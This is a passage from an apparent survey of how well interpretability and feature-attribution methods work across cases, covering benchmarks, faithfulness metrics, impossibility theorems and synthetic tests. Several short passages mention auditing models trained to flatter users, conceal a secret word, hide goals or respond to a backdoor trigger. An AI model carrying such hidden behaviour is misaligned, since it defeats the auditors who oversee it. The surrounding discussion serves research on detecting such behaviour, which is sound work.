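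The groups depend on two thresholds, one for the algorithm and one for the forest, and Nikolikj and colleagues say they chose both only for illustration. Some problems changed group because the prediction error was 17% instead of 15%. The explanations are also only as reliable as SHAP. Finally, the method handles one algorithm at a time and does not compare algorithms, so a researcher would need a separate analysis for every method in the portfolio.

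### A map of one dataset

In all of these studies, a case is a whole problem or dataset. *PyHard* (Paiva, Valeriano and colleagues, 2021) instead applies instance space analysis within a single dataset, so each data point is a case. The methods are seven standard classifiers, and a classifier's performance on a point depends on the probability it gives to the correct label when the point is held out of training.

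The features measure how hard a point should be to classify, such as the share of its nearest neighbours that have a different label and the depth at which a decision tree classifies it. PyHard also computes an overall hardness, which is 1 minus the average probability that the seven classifiers give to the correct label. Points with a hardness below 0.4 count as easy. PyHard rotates each map so that hard points are at the upper left and easy ones at the lower right.

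Paiva and colleagues applied instance space analysis to records of 5,156 people in a Brazilian city who had tested positive for COVID-19, half of whom later went to hospital. The classifiers had to predict who went to hospital from age, sex, symptoms and existing illnesses. Most people were easy to classify, but three small groups were hard. The researchers checked the original records and found that one group contained people wrongly listed as not hospitalised, as well as unusual cases such as people who had sought hospital care too late. Another consisted of people who had gone to hospital with few and mild symptoms, possibly because their forms were incomplete. Some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes were therefore errors in the data, which an average accuracy would not have revealed.

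Several of PyHard's hardness measures use the correct label, so they can't be computed for a new patient whose outcome is unknown. The map can show which existing records should be rechecked and where each classifier has been reliable, but it isn't enough on its own to choose a classifier for a new patient.

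## What counts as a case, a right answer and a success

An instance space is built from a table of scores. For university timetabling, the table is easy to fill in because a program can count the clashes. In interpretability, researchers must first decide what each row represents, what the right answer is and how to score a method's output, and any of these decisions can change the resulting instance space.

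### What a case is

A case is one model together with one question about it, and the question has to be exact. "How does this model add numbers?" leaves open which sums count, what form the answer may take and how to measure its errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that wants interpretability to adopt the standards of statistics, offers a way to settle these points. The researcher fixes the model and the distribution of inputs that make up the behaviour, such as arithmetic prompts, and then specifies an interpretability task with three parts:

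- the queries that a good explanation should answer, such as "what would the output be if we set this activation to zero?", with a weight for each;
- the set of allowed explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes;
- a measure of the error in an explanation's answers.

In a map, the model, the inputs and the queries define the case, and the error measure defines the score. The allowed explanations are harder to place because the method often determines them. A probe can only return a linear rule, and circuit tracing can only return a graph. Methods this different can share a row only if the researcher scores their answers to the same queries.

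Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model to flatter users, one on example conversations and the other on documents that describe the flattery. The two models may behave identically on every prompt anyone tries, but they are separate cases because their weights differ and a white-box method may succeed on one and fail on the other. The training procedure is then a feature of each case. Merging the two into a single "flattery" case would average away the effect of training, which is the kind of effect a map should show.

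One model can also supply several cases. An auditor might ask whether a model is concealing a secret word, and also what the word is. A linear probe might answer the first question but can't name the word, while an activation oracle might be able to name it. So it makes little sense to call a method good or bad on a model without specifying the question.

Audits complicate the definition because the score depends on who uses the tool as well as on the tool and the model. An investigator agent, a language model that uses audit tools by itself, may receive good evidence from a tool and fail to use it, when a human expert with the same tool might have solved the case. In the table, the user is best counted as part of the method, because an auditor cannot choose the model but can choose who investigates it. The same tool used by two different agents should therefore count as two methods. The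 prompts and the time limit should also count as part of the method, since a tool can appear to help only because it came with better prompts.

Cases also differ in size. In the hospital data that Paiva and colleagues mapped, each point was one patient, while in timetabling it was a whole problem. For an auditor choosing tools, each point should be a whole model, because a map of one network's individual predictions can show where an attribution method fails on that network but not whether it will work on another.

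The size of a case also determines how much evidence there is. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that compares 17 methods using 20 metrics. It contains 326,790 saliency maps, which are pictures of how much each part of an input mattered, and covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and architecture. But it has only nine datasets with three models each, so a plot with one point per model would have 27 points. A researcher could instead plot thousands of single predictions, and a selector trained on some of them might do very well on the rest. That would be weak evidence of how it would do on a 28th model, because the training and test predictions would come from the same 27 models. To find out how a selector does on new models, the researcher has to hold out whole models.

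### Four ways to measure success

The most direct measure of success is whether a method's output agrees with an answer deliberately trained into the model, such as the decision rules in Zhong and colleagues' model organisms. This works only if the model learned what its trainers intended. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that even in datasets built to have known answers, the labels may not match how the model decides. A network trained to recognise digits pasted onto photographs might use the background, and a method that correctly reported this would be marked wrong. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing the model on inputs where the intended rule and the likely shortcuts give different outputs.

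Most models have no planted truth, so researchers often fall back on faithfulness metrics, which test whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour. Pixel-Flipping, for example, removes pixels in order of their attribution scores and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. A steep fall suggests that the high-scoring pixels mattered, but it might also happen because the model has never seen images with missing pixels. Hedström and colleagues cite several studies in which changing how the pixels were masked, for instance from random noise to black, changed which attribution method scored best.

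A third test is whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do on inputs they have not tried. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use two such questions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The first is whether raising a feature, such as a loan applicant's income, would raise or lower the output. The second is whether the output reacts to the feature at all, which matters if the feature is irrelevant, like a watermark on an X-ray. To get the true answers, they make 20 copies of an example, vary the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and run the model on each copy.

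This needs no planted truth and works on any model that researchers can query. It is much less useful for rare behaviour. If a backdoor activates only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, a random sample of prompts will almost certainly not include that phrase, and an explanation that omits the backdoor will get a perfect score.

An auditor may care most about whether the tool helps an investigator reach the right conclusion. This measure is the closest to practice but the hardest to interpret, because skill, luck and effort also affect the result. At a minimum, it needs a comparison with the same investigator working without the tool. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves out studies of what people understand, but adds that a benchmark of usefulness can still reward meaningless explanations if it has no baseline and no estimate of uncertainty.

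A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an accurate list of 10,000 relevant connections might predict a model's behaviour perfectly but be too long for a person with only an afternoon to use.

### How the metric changes the ranking

Metrics meant to measure the same property can rank the same methods very differently. Hedström and colleagues trained a network on digits pasted onto photographs and compared three attribution methods using different faithfulness metrics. Plain gradients ranked first on one metric and last on another.

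The MetaQuantus framework tests the metrics themselves. Without true explanations, nobody can check directly whether a metric measures faithfulness, so MetaQuantus checks whether it behaves sensibly. If a change to the image or the model is too small to alter the predicted class, the metric should give similar scores and rank the methods in the same order. If the change is large enough to alter the prediction, the scores should get worse. In one test, the small change adds noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel and the large change adds noise of up to 1. MetaQuantus combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

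On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Pixel-Flipping scored 0.70 and another metric, Faithfulness Correlation, scored 0.48. After the small changes, only about a third of the ranks that Faithfulness Correlation gave to the three attribution methods stayed the same, which is what shuffling them at random would produce on average. Perhaps the methods were nearly tied and a little noise reordered them. Even so, a table of winners based on this metric would mostly reflect chance, and a selector could learn little from it.

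Klein and colleagues found similar disagreement on a larger scale with LATEC, which has 11 metrics for faithfulness, six for robustness (whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly) and three for complexity (whether it is concise). On images, LRP Attention, which combines relevance propagation with a transformer's attention weights, ranked first of 17 methods on three of the faithfulness metrics and last on a fourth, a spread that its median rank of 6 does not show.

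They also tested whether the metrics agreed about each method more than random rankings would. For four of the methods, including Occlusion and DeepLIFT, agreement was significantly better than chance in only about 27% of the combinations tested. The metrics usually agreed about Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that only queries the model, but on images this was largely because they ranked it near the bottom.

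A method's footprint can depend on the choice of metric, which is a serious problem for footprints. Suppose a researcher calls a method good if it ranks in the top five, and suppose LRP Attention ranks the same on every image transformer as it does overall. Its footprint would cover all of these models under ROAD, one of the metrics on which it came first, and none of them under Sufficiency, on which it came last, even though the models, features and explanations would be the same.

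Averaging the metrics would give LRP Attention a middling score everywhere, which would mislead in the same way as averaging over cases. It is better to draw a separate footprint for each metric and look for regions where they overlap. But metrics can also agree for bad reasons. LATEC's three complexity metrics hardly ever disagreed, and they rated explanations that highlight one compact region as more complex than those that highlight scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues think this is counter-intuitive and trace it to the fact that all three metrics treat each pixel separately, ignoring whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other. In discussing MetaQuantus, Hedström and colleagues similarly warn that a metric can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

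LATEC's results are also somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to build a map. Once Klein and colleagues had combined the metrics, the rankings of methods usually changed little between datasets or architectures with the same kind of input, but changed a lot between kinds of input. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, which represent three-dimensional objects as sets of points. The kind of input would therefore be a useful feature, though a selector would have less to gain among image models alone.

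### Whether the question has one right answer

So far the difficulty has been in measuring how close an answer comes to the truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible answers may fit the model equally well. Its argument has four premises:

1. To explain a model is to choose, from the allowed explanations, the one whose answers to the chosen queries have the lowest expected error.
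2. The evidence picks out a single explanation only if exactly one has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences that don't matter. Statisticians call a task with this property identifiable.
3. In most common interpretability tasks, several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error.
4. More data of the same kind cannot break the tie, because the explanations would still be tied if the data were unlimited.

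If a method returns only one of the tied explanations, something unrelated to the model, such as the random seed, must therefore determine which one. This would account for several familiar complaints about interpretability: explanations change when researchers make minor changes to their procedure, they fail on new inputs, and methods find them even in networks with random weights.

The paper gives two sources of ties. One is underspecification, where the data are insufficient to distinguish the candidates, as when many different probes fit the same labelled examples. The other is overdetermination, where the model contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone.

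A tiny network illustrates overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit responsible by setting nodes to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. It does on every input, whether the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out keeping both, but A and B play identical roles, so the researcher has no reasonable basis for choosing between them.

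A richer set of queries does distinguish the circuits. If the researcher forces A to be 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input is. The circuit that contains only B predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

The paper's remedy is to state the task, report the error that remains even with the best explanation, and then either report every explanation that ties or change the task so that fewer do. Restricting the allowed explanations helps mainly with underspecification, and asking more queries, especially about interventions, helps mainly with overdetermination. If some allowed explanation answers every query correctly, asking fewer queries never helps, because it can only increase the number of explanations that do so.

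Researchers should also run the same method on a network that has nothing relevant to find. The paper takes its name from a neuroscience study of 2009, which placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity related to their emotions. The equivalent for a language model is a copy with random weights. If B such copies give B scores, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

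is the p-value, and a small one is evidence that the result reflects training. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

In one experiment, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second experiment, probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the words at the input) and survives a pass through random layers.

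A map based on raw probe accuracy could show a large footprint for probes in a region where they would do about as well on an untrained network. Scoring each method by its improvement over copies of the network with random weights would fix this, but it would require running every method many more times.

Premises 2 and 4 of the argument for non-identifiability are close to being definitions. Some researchers would reject premise 1 and say that a network implements one particular algorithm, which interpretability should discover. The paper's reply that they too need evidence that singles out that algorithm seems right.

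Premise 3 is much less secure. It rests on exhaustive searches of toy models and many fragile results in larger ones. The two-node network proves that ties can occur but not that they are common, and some of the fragility may be ordinary noise, which the paper counts as a separate problem. Many of an auditor's questions also have single answers. The paper accepts that the effect of a specified intervention on the output is identifiable, but disputes the further claim that a component with a large effect is where the mechanism is located.

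For a map, non-identifiability matters mostly because an answer key may omit equally good answers. Suppose the key for the two-node network lists only the circuit through A, and a method returns A half the time and B half the time. The method will score 50%, and researchers may waste months looking for a feature that explains its failures. The key should accept every tied answer, or the researchers should ask a question that has only one answer. The paper also supports treating the model and the question together as the case, because it defines identifiability for a task and system combined, not for the network alone. Redundant pathways might be a good feature for predicting which methods will struggle, although according to the paper, finding the interventions that separate them in a large network is an open problem.

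### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model will respond to a change in its input. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

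With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(baseline), whatever the method. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The model f(x) = x gets a score of 1 − 0 = 1. A second model rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls by 1 for every unit increase in x. Its output at x = 1 is also 1, so it gets the same score. Raising x above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but nobody can tell which will happen from the score alone. The gradient at x = 1 distinguishes them, since it is +1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

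The general theorem shows that for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart, there are models that show them and receive the same score. If a test uses only the scores, its chance of correctly detecting one behaviour (sensitivity) and its chance of correctly detecting the other (specificity) obey

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where both are worst cases over all the models considered. A coin flip achieves 50% on each, and no test based on the scores can beat that trade-off.

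Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it as if it covered every attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are always right about whether the output reacts to a small enough change.

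A worst case over all possible models might have little to do with the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on 20 examples per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables learn simpler functions, but they did not test this.

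If an auditor knows only that the model is a neural network, the theorem rules out any region of the map where SHAP is guaranteed to answer this kind of question. But the experiments show variation between cases, which makes a map useful. Bilodeau and colleagues say that without "strong additional knowledge" there is no way to know in advance whether a method will work, and the features of a case are an attempt to supply that knowledge.

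Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show which kinds of knowledge about a model are enough to make an explanation informative. They consider every function that the model could be, given what the user knows and the model's prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it further narrows the possible predictions for other inputs. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at a point is uninformative, because the function could behave differently immediately beyond that point. Knowing that the gradient is never steep doesn't help unless the user also knows that it can't change quickly. Similarly, SHAP is informative about decision trees if their depth has a known limit, but not if their depth is unlimited.

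These results support maps because they identify a property, the complexity of the function, that separates success from failure. But "informative" is a weak standard, which an explanation can meet by ruling out a few possibilities in a tiny region around the input. Whether an explanation is informative also depends on the limit on complexity that the auditor knows about. If a model is simple but the auditor has no evidence that it is, the auditor learns no more from the explanation than if the model were complicated.

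*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which holds even for extremely simple functions that involve a single group of correlated features. A linear attribution, which gives each feature one score, cannot represent these functions, but scores for groups of features can. A map would therefore need at least one feature for the function's complexity and another for how its inputs depend on each other.

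Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why attribution methods disagree in the first place. They show that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to approximate the model f near an input x<sub>0</sub> with a simpler model g, usually a linear one:

g* = the g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over random perturbations of x<sub>0</sub>.

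The methods differ in the perturbations they use and in how they measure the loss. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and matches the gradients of f and g. As the noise shrinks to zero, it reduces to plain gradients. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion switch features off and match the outputs. When two of these methods disagree, each may be correct for the perturbations it uses.

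Han and colleagues then prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If every simple model differs from f by at least d somewhere, then any explanation, however accurate near the input, has an error of at least d on some other set of perturbations. For example, if f(x) = x² between 0 and 2 and the simple models are straight lines, the best line overall is 2x − 0.5. Its maximum error is 0.5, so d is 0.5. The gradient at x = 1 gives the line 2x − 1, which is almost perfect near 1 but wrong by 1 at both ends.

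This theorem has little in common with Wolpert and Macready's except its name. It holds for a single model, not just on average over all possible functions. Its key assumption is that f is more complicated than the explanation is allowed to be. If f is a straight line, d is zero and the theorem is trivial. The theorem also doesn't show that the bad perturbations are ones anybody cares about.

Han and colleagues applied explanation methods to a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They judged each method by how little the prediction changed when they altered the features it rated unimportant. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. The best methods in each test were those whose own perturbations resembled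 the test's, which probably explains some of the disagreement among faithfulness metrics in LATEC too.

Han and colleagues' result supports choosing a method to suit the question, because different questions have different best methods. They recommend methods that add noise when the inputs are continuous and methods that switch features off when the inputs are binary. But the result also suggests that some maps of which method works where are unnecessary. Once the user has specified the perturbations of interest, the best simple model is the one fitted to exactly those perturbations, so there is no need to predict which ready-made method will come closest.

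Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They show that if a model's output can't change too steeply, a user can find out whether it reacts to a feature by running the model many times. For ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so direct testing isn't practical for every question, but it belongs in the portfolio wherever it is feasible. A map is more useful for questions that nobody can settle by running the model, such as whether the model has a hidden goal that no known prompt reveals. The true answers to those questions are known only when somebody has planted them, so the map has to be built from model organisms.

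## Properties of the data and of the learned function

The formulas for attribution methods suggest several features for a map: whether the model's function is linear, whether its inputs interact, whether they are correlated, how many are irrelevant, and which architecture computes the function. Two inputs interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as a drug's effect may depend on what else the patient takes.

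### A sum and a product

Two models, the sum 2x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and the product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, have the same gradient at the example x<sub>1</sub> = 1, x<sub>2</sub> = 2. The table gives each method's scores for x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> in this example, assuming the inputs are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
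| Gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline 0) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| SHAP | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, samples centred on the example | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| LIME, default sampling with 20 inputs | 2, 1 | 0.16, 0.08 |

For the sum, the methods differ only in whether they multiply by the input. For the product, SHAP gives each input half the credit, because the average output reaches 2 only when both inputs are fixed. Fixing x<sub>1</sub> alone leaves it at 0, since x<sub>2</sub> averages 0.

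LIME's result depends on where it samples. Let the samples be x<sub>1</sub> = a + u and x<sub>2</sub> = b + v, where (a, b) is their centre and u and v are independent random changes. Then

x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> = ab + bu + av + uv.

The best linear fit has slope b for x<sub>1</sub> and slope a for x<sub>2</sub>. The last term, uv, is uncorrelated with both u and v, so a linear model can't capture any of it. If the samples are centred on the example, the slopes are 2 and 1, the same as the gradient. If they are centred on (0, 0), both slopes are zero, and LIME assigns no importance to either input even though the two inputs fully determine the output.

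LIME's standard software for tabular data is closer to the second situation. By default it samples around the average of the training data and gives more weight to samples near the example, but this weighting broadens as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs, the weighted centre of the samples lies only about 8% of the way from the average to the example, which shrinks the slopes to 0.16 and 0.08. With 1,000 samples, every slope also has a random error of about 0.03, including the slopes of inputs that the model ignores. LIME should therefore do well on linear functions however it samples, and badly on interactions among many inputs.

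### Three tasks with known formulas

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested this kind of prediction on three synthetic tasks, each with 5,000 examples, 20 inputs and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five inputs. The sparse nonlinear task also uses five inputs, but combines them through sines, squares and a product. The interaction task uses six inputs in scores such as x<sub>0</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>. In each task, the other inputs are irrelevant. An input's true attribution is the size of the true score's gradient with respect to that input, multiplied by the input's distance from the average.

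Katakam repeated each task with four random seeds, generating new data and training one network each time. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the method's scores and the true scores, calculated only on test examples that the network classified correctly. It is 1 if both sets of scores give the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
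|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| Highest possible score | 0.76 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.62–0.70 |

The last row follows from the design and is not Katakam's. The irrelevant inputs all have a true attribution of zero, so a method that gives them slightly different scores can't reproduce the tie. The row is based on the assumption that the true attributions are always for a single class's score, as they are in the linear task, which would make only two to four inputs relevant in each nonlinear example.

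The lower maximum could therefore explain all of SHAP's fall from 0.642 to 0.511. LIME's fall is much too large for that, because LIME reaches only about a third of the maximum on the interaction task. The share of attribution that goes to irrelevant inputs does not depend on ties, and it rises across the three tasks for both methods, from 17% to 62% and 63% for LIME, and from 16% to 41% and 50% for SHAP. This rise fits the worked example, but the benchmark can't separate the effect of interactions from that of other nonlinearity, because the sparse nonlinear task also contains a product.

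The answer key also has the weakness that Hedström and colleagues warn of, because it comes from the formulas rather than the trained networks. On the nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted every training label, including the noise, so they may use some inputs that the key treats as irrelevant. The labels also depend only on differences between the class scores. Adding the same function to all three scores would leave every label unchanged, so a network trained on the labels cannot recover the particular scores in the key. This probably helps explain why gradient × input reaches only 0.521 on the linear task, even though the same formula defines the key.

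*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) offers a way to separate these errors by running each synthetic experiment twice. The first run uses the true function as the model, so any error comes from the explanation method. The second uses a model fitted to data, and the extra error comes from imperfect fitting.

Katakam also proposes a new method, AGOP-IxG, which has the highest rank correlation on all three tasks. It averages information about gradients over the training data, uses it to filter out directions in which the output rarely changes, and multiplies the filtered gradient by the input. An answer key based on gradient × input favors such a method, and the other methods ran with default settings. This conflict of interest is less likely to have affected the comparison between LIME and SHAP, though LIME might have done better on interactions with narrower sampling.

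Even if the results are right, a selector that picks a method for each task would improve little on always using the best single method. Among the four established methods, SHAP has the highest average, 0.540. Switching to LIME for the linear task raises the average to 0.558, a gain of 0.018, and LIME's lead on that task is about as large as the variation between seeds. Adding AGOP-IxG to the portfolio reduces the gain to zero, because it scores best on every task.

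Katakam also ran a retraining test on two real datasets, one about income and one about credit card default. The test averages each method's scores over the training data, replaces the top-ranked inputs with their mean values, retrains the network and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. The five methods nearly tied, with areas under the accuracy curve from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data (lower is better). AGOP-IxG came last on the income data and third on the credit data.

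Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important inputs. But the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them, which is hard to tell without a random ranking for comparison. On the income data, accuracy even rose slightly after the first removals for four of the methods, which suggests that other inputs carried the same information. The test also measures average importance, so it can't contradict the synthetic results about single predictions.

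### Different kinds of interaction

Building the network by hand is one way to avoid the problem with the answer key. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of small networks directly so that each performs one known operation. On a weighted sum, every method was almost perfect, with a mean squared error of at most 0.005.

The methods' errors differed between two kinds of interaction. In one, a yes-or-no input changes the weight of another input, as age group might change how much salary matters to a credit score. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input made no errors here, while LIME's error was about 0.09 to 0.10 and Kernel SHAP's was 0.128. In the other, one input cancels another's effect. The gradient methods had an error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling, which estimates SHAP's values by adding inputs in random orders. When the cancelling input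 is active, it pushes hidden units to zero, where their gradient is also zero, so the gradient methods attribute nothing to either input. Shapley sampling can detect the cancellation because it tries the inputs in different combinations.

The best method therefore depends on the kind of interaction as well as its strength. The best method's advantage is much less clear on trained networks. On the switching task, all the methods had errors between 0.07 and 0.13, with standard deviations about as large as the differences between methods. On the cancelling task, Integrated Gradients improved to 0.060, close to Shapley sampling's 0.068. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish.

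Kernel SHAP's error on the handmade cancelling task was 0.470, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling, although both estimate Shapley values. Most of this difference presumably comes from estimation error, so a benchmark should treat the number of samples as part of the method.

An auditor can estimate the strength of interactions without an answer key. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use partial dependence curves, which show a model's average output as one input varies while the others keep their values from the data. Adding up the curves gives a simple predictor. They prove that if the inputs are independent, this predictor is the best possible approximation to the model that treats each input separately. For a product of two such inputs with averages of zero,

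average of x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> given x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> × average of x<sub>2</sub> = 0,

so both curves are flat and the predictor captures nothing. The share of the model's variance that the predictor misses is then exactly the share due to interactions. This makes it a promising feature for a map, as long as the inputs are close to independent.

### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs makes a correct attribution harder to define. Suppose x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are always equal in the data and the model's output is x<sub>1</sub>. The gradient gives all the credit to x<sub>1</sub>, as does interventional SHAP, which varies each input regardless of the others. Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation and divides the credit equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor, so a report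 of "the Shapley value" is incomplete unless it names the version.

A model that used only x<sub>2</sub> would make the same predictions on this data. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) therefore generates synthetic data with independent inputs. Otherwise, an accurate model could rely on irrelevant inputs that are correlated with relevant ones, and the answer key would not match the inputs the model uses.

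Correlation between inputs can also make an input useful when that input has no relationship with the target. Suppose x<sub>1</sub> is a signal plus noise and x<sub>2</sub> is the noise alone. The model x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> recovers the signal perfectly. Statisticians call x<sub>2</sub> a suppressor variable. The gradient is −1 for x<sub>2</sub>, so attribution methods assign it importance. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) counts this as a false positive because x<sub>2</sub> carries no information about the target on its own. But the model does use x<sub>2</sub>, so the attribution is correct for an auditor who wants to know how the model works.

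Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on images of one or two simple shapes against backgrounds of independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, which creates suppressors. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random scores or an edge-detection filter.

Selbæk and Hammer measured how correlation between inputs affects the comparison between SHAP and partial dependence. They turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gave for each input, then checked how much of the variance in the model's output the predictor reproduced on new data. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence in all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. On real data, SHAP was better for 12 of 13 datasets, with an average lead of 0.096.

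They conclude that correlation decides the ranking, which is plausible, but real datasets differ from the synthetic designs in many other ways. SHAP's lead also shrinks to 0.018 when each input's curve is rescaled to fit the model better, so most of its advantage comes from getting the size of the effects right. LIME gains even more from rescaling, rising from 0.540 to 0.762, because its fitting procedure shrinks the slopes.

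The benefit of rescaling partial dependence curves could serve as a feature for a map. Calculating it takes little compute and requires no ground truth. In theory, rescaling has no benefit when the inputs are independent and there is enough data. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85, it improved the fit by 59% for neural networks but only 4% for random forests, so the feature would need a separate scale for each type of model.

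### Architecture

Selbæk and Hammer suggest that this difference arises because partial dependence combines input values that may never occur together, such as the height of an adult and the weight of a baby. A random forest's output stays reasonable on such inputs because it can only return averages of values from its training data, while a neural network extrapolates and may return something extreme. Selbæk and Hammer did not test this explanation directly.

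Lee and colleagues compared two image architectures on pictures of shapes and dinosaurs against textured backgrounds. For a convolutional network, which processes an image by combining small neighbouring patches, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell inside the object. For a vision transformer, which can relate distant patches from the start, only 68% to 71% did. The transformer may have used more of the background, in which case the lower figure isn't an error. The three attribution methods they tried scored within a few points of each other on each architecture, so this result gives no reason to change method.

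The reason to change methods seems clearer for text. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. On the version that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time identified the trigger with a perfect score of 1.00, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.04. This may be because Integrated Gradients follows a path between two inputs, and no meaningful text lies halfway between two words. On the less reliable version, no method scored above 0.08.

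The widest comparison of architectures covers graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes joined by edges, such as molecules. In each layer, every node combines its own information with that of its neighbours. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 explanation methods on eight architectures and six datasets with planted patterns, such as a grid of nodes attached to a random graph. The analysis included only networks with at least 95% training accuracy.

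The best kind of method depended on the task. Methods that scored edges did better on average than methods that scored nodes when the network classified whole graphs, but worse when it classified single nodes. Longa and colleagues suggest that scoring nodes is enough for single-node classification because a node's neighbourhood already limits what can matter. The effect of the network's architecture also depended on the task. The GIN architecture was the hardest to explain for whole graphs, but explanations of it were the most faithful to the network for single nodes. GCN was the easiest to explain for whole graphs, which may be because researchers developed most of the methods on it.

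They also found that networks often learn to recognise only one class and choose the other by default. In one dataset, graphs in the first class contained a grid or a house-shaped pattern, and those in the second contained both. Explanations that matched these planted patterns could also fit the network's behaviour for the second class, but generally fitted it poorly for the first. The predicted class may therefore be a useful feature, even when the model and method stay the same.

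### What benchmarks on real data add

Agarwal and colleagues applied six methods to logistic regression models of real data. On a credit dataset, plain gradients had a perfect rank correlation with the answer key, LIME reached 0.946 and SHAP only 0.291. The perfect score for gradients implies that the key consists of the model's weights. SHAP instead multiplies each weight by the input's distance from its average, as in the first column of the worked example. This difference explains SHAP's low score, which therefore doesn't contradict the other results on linear functions.

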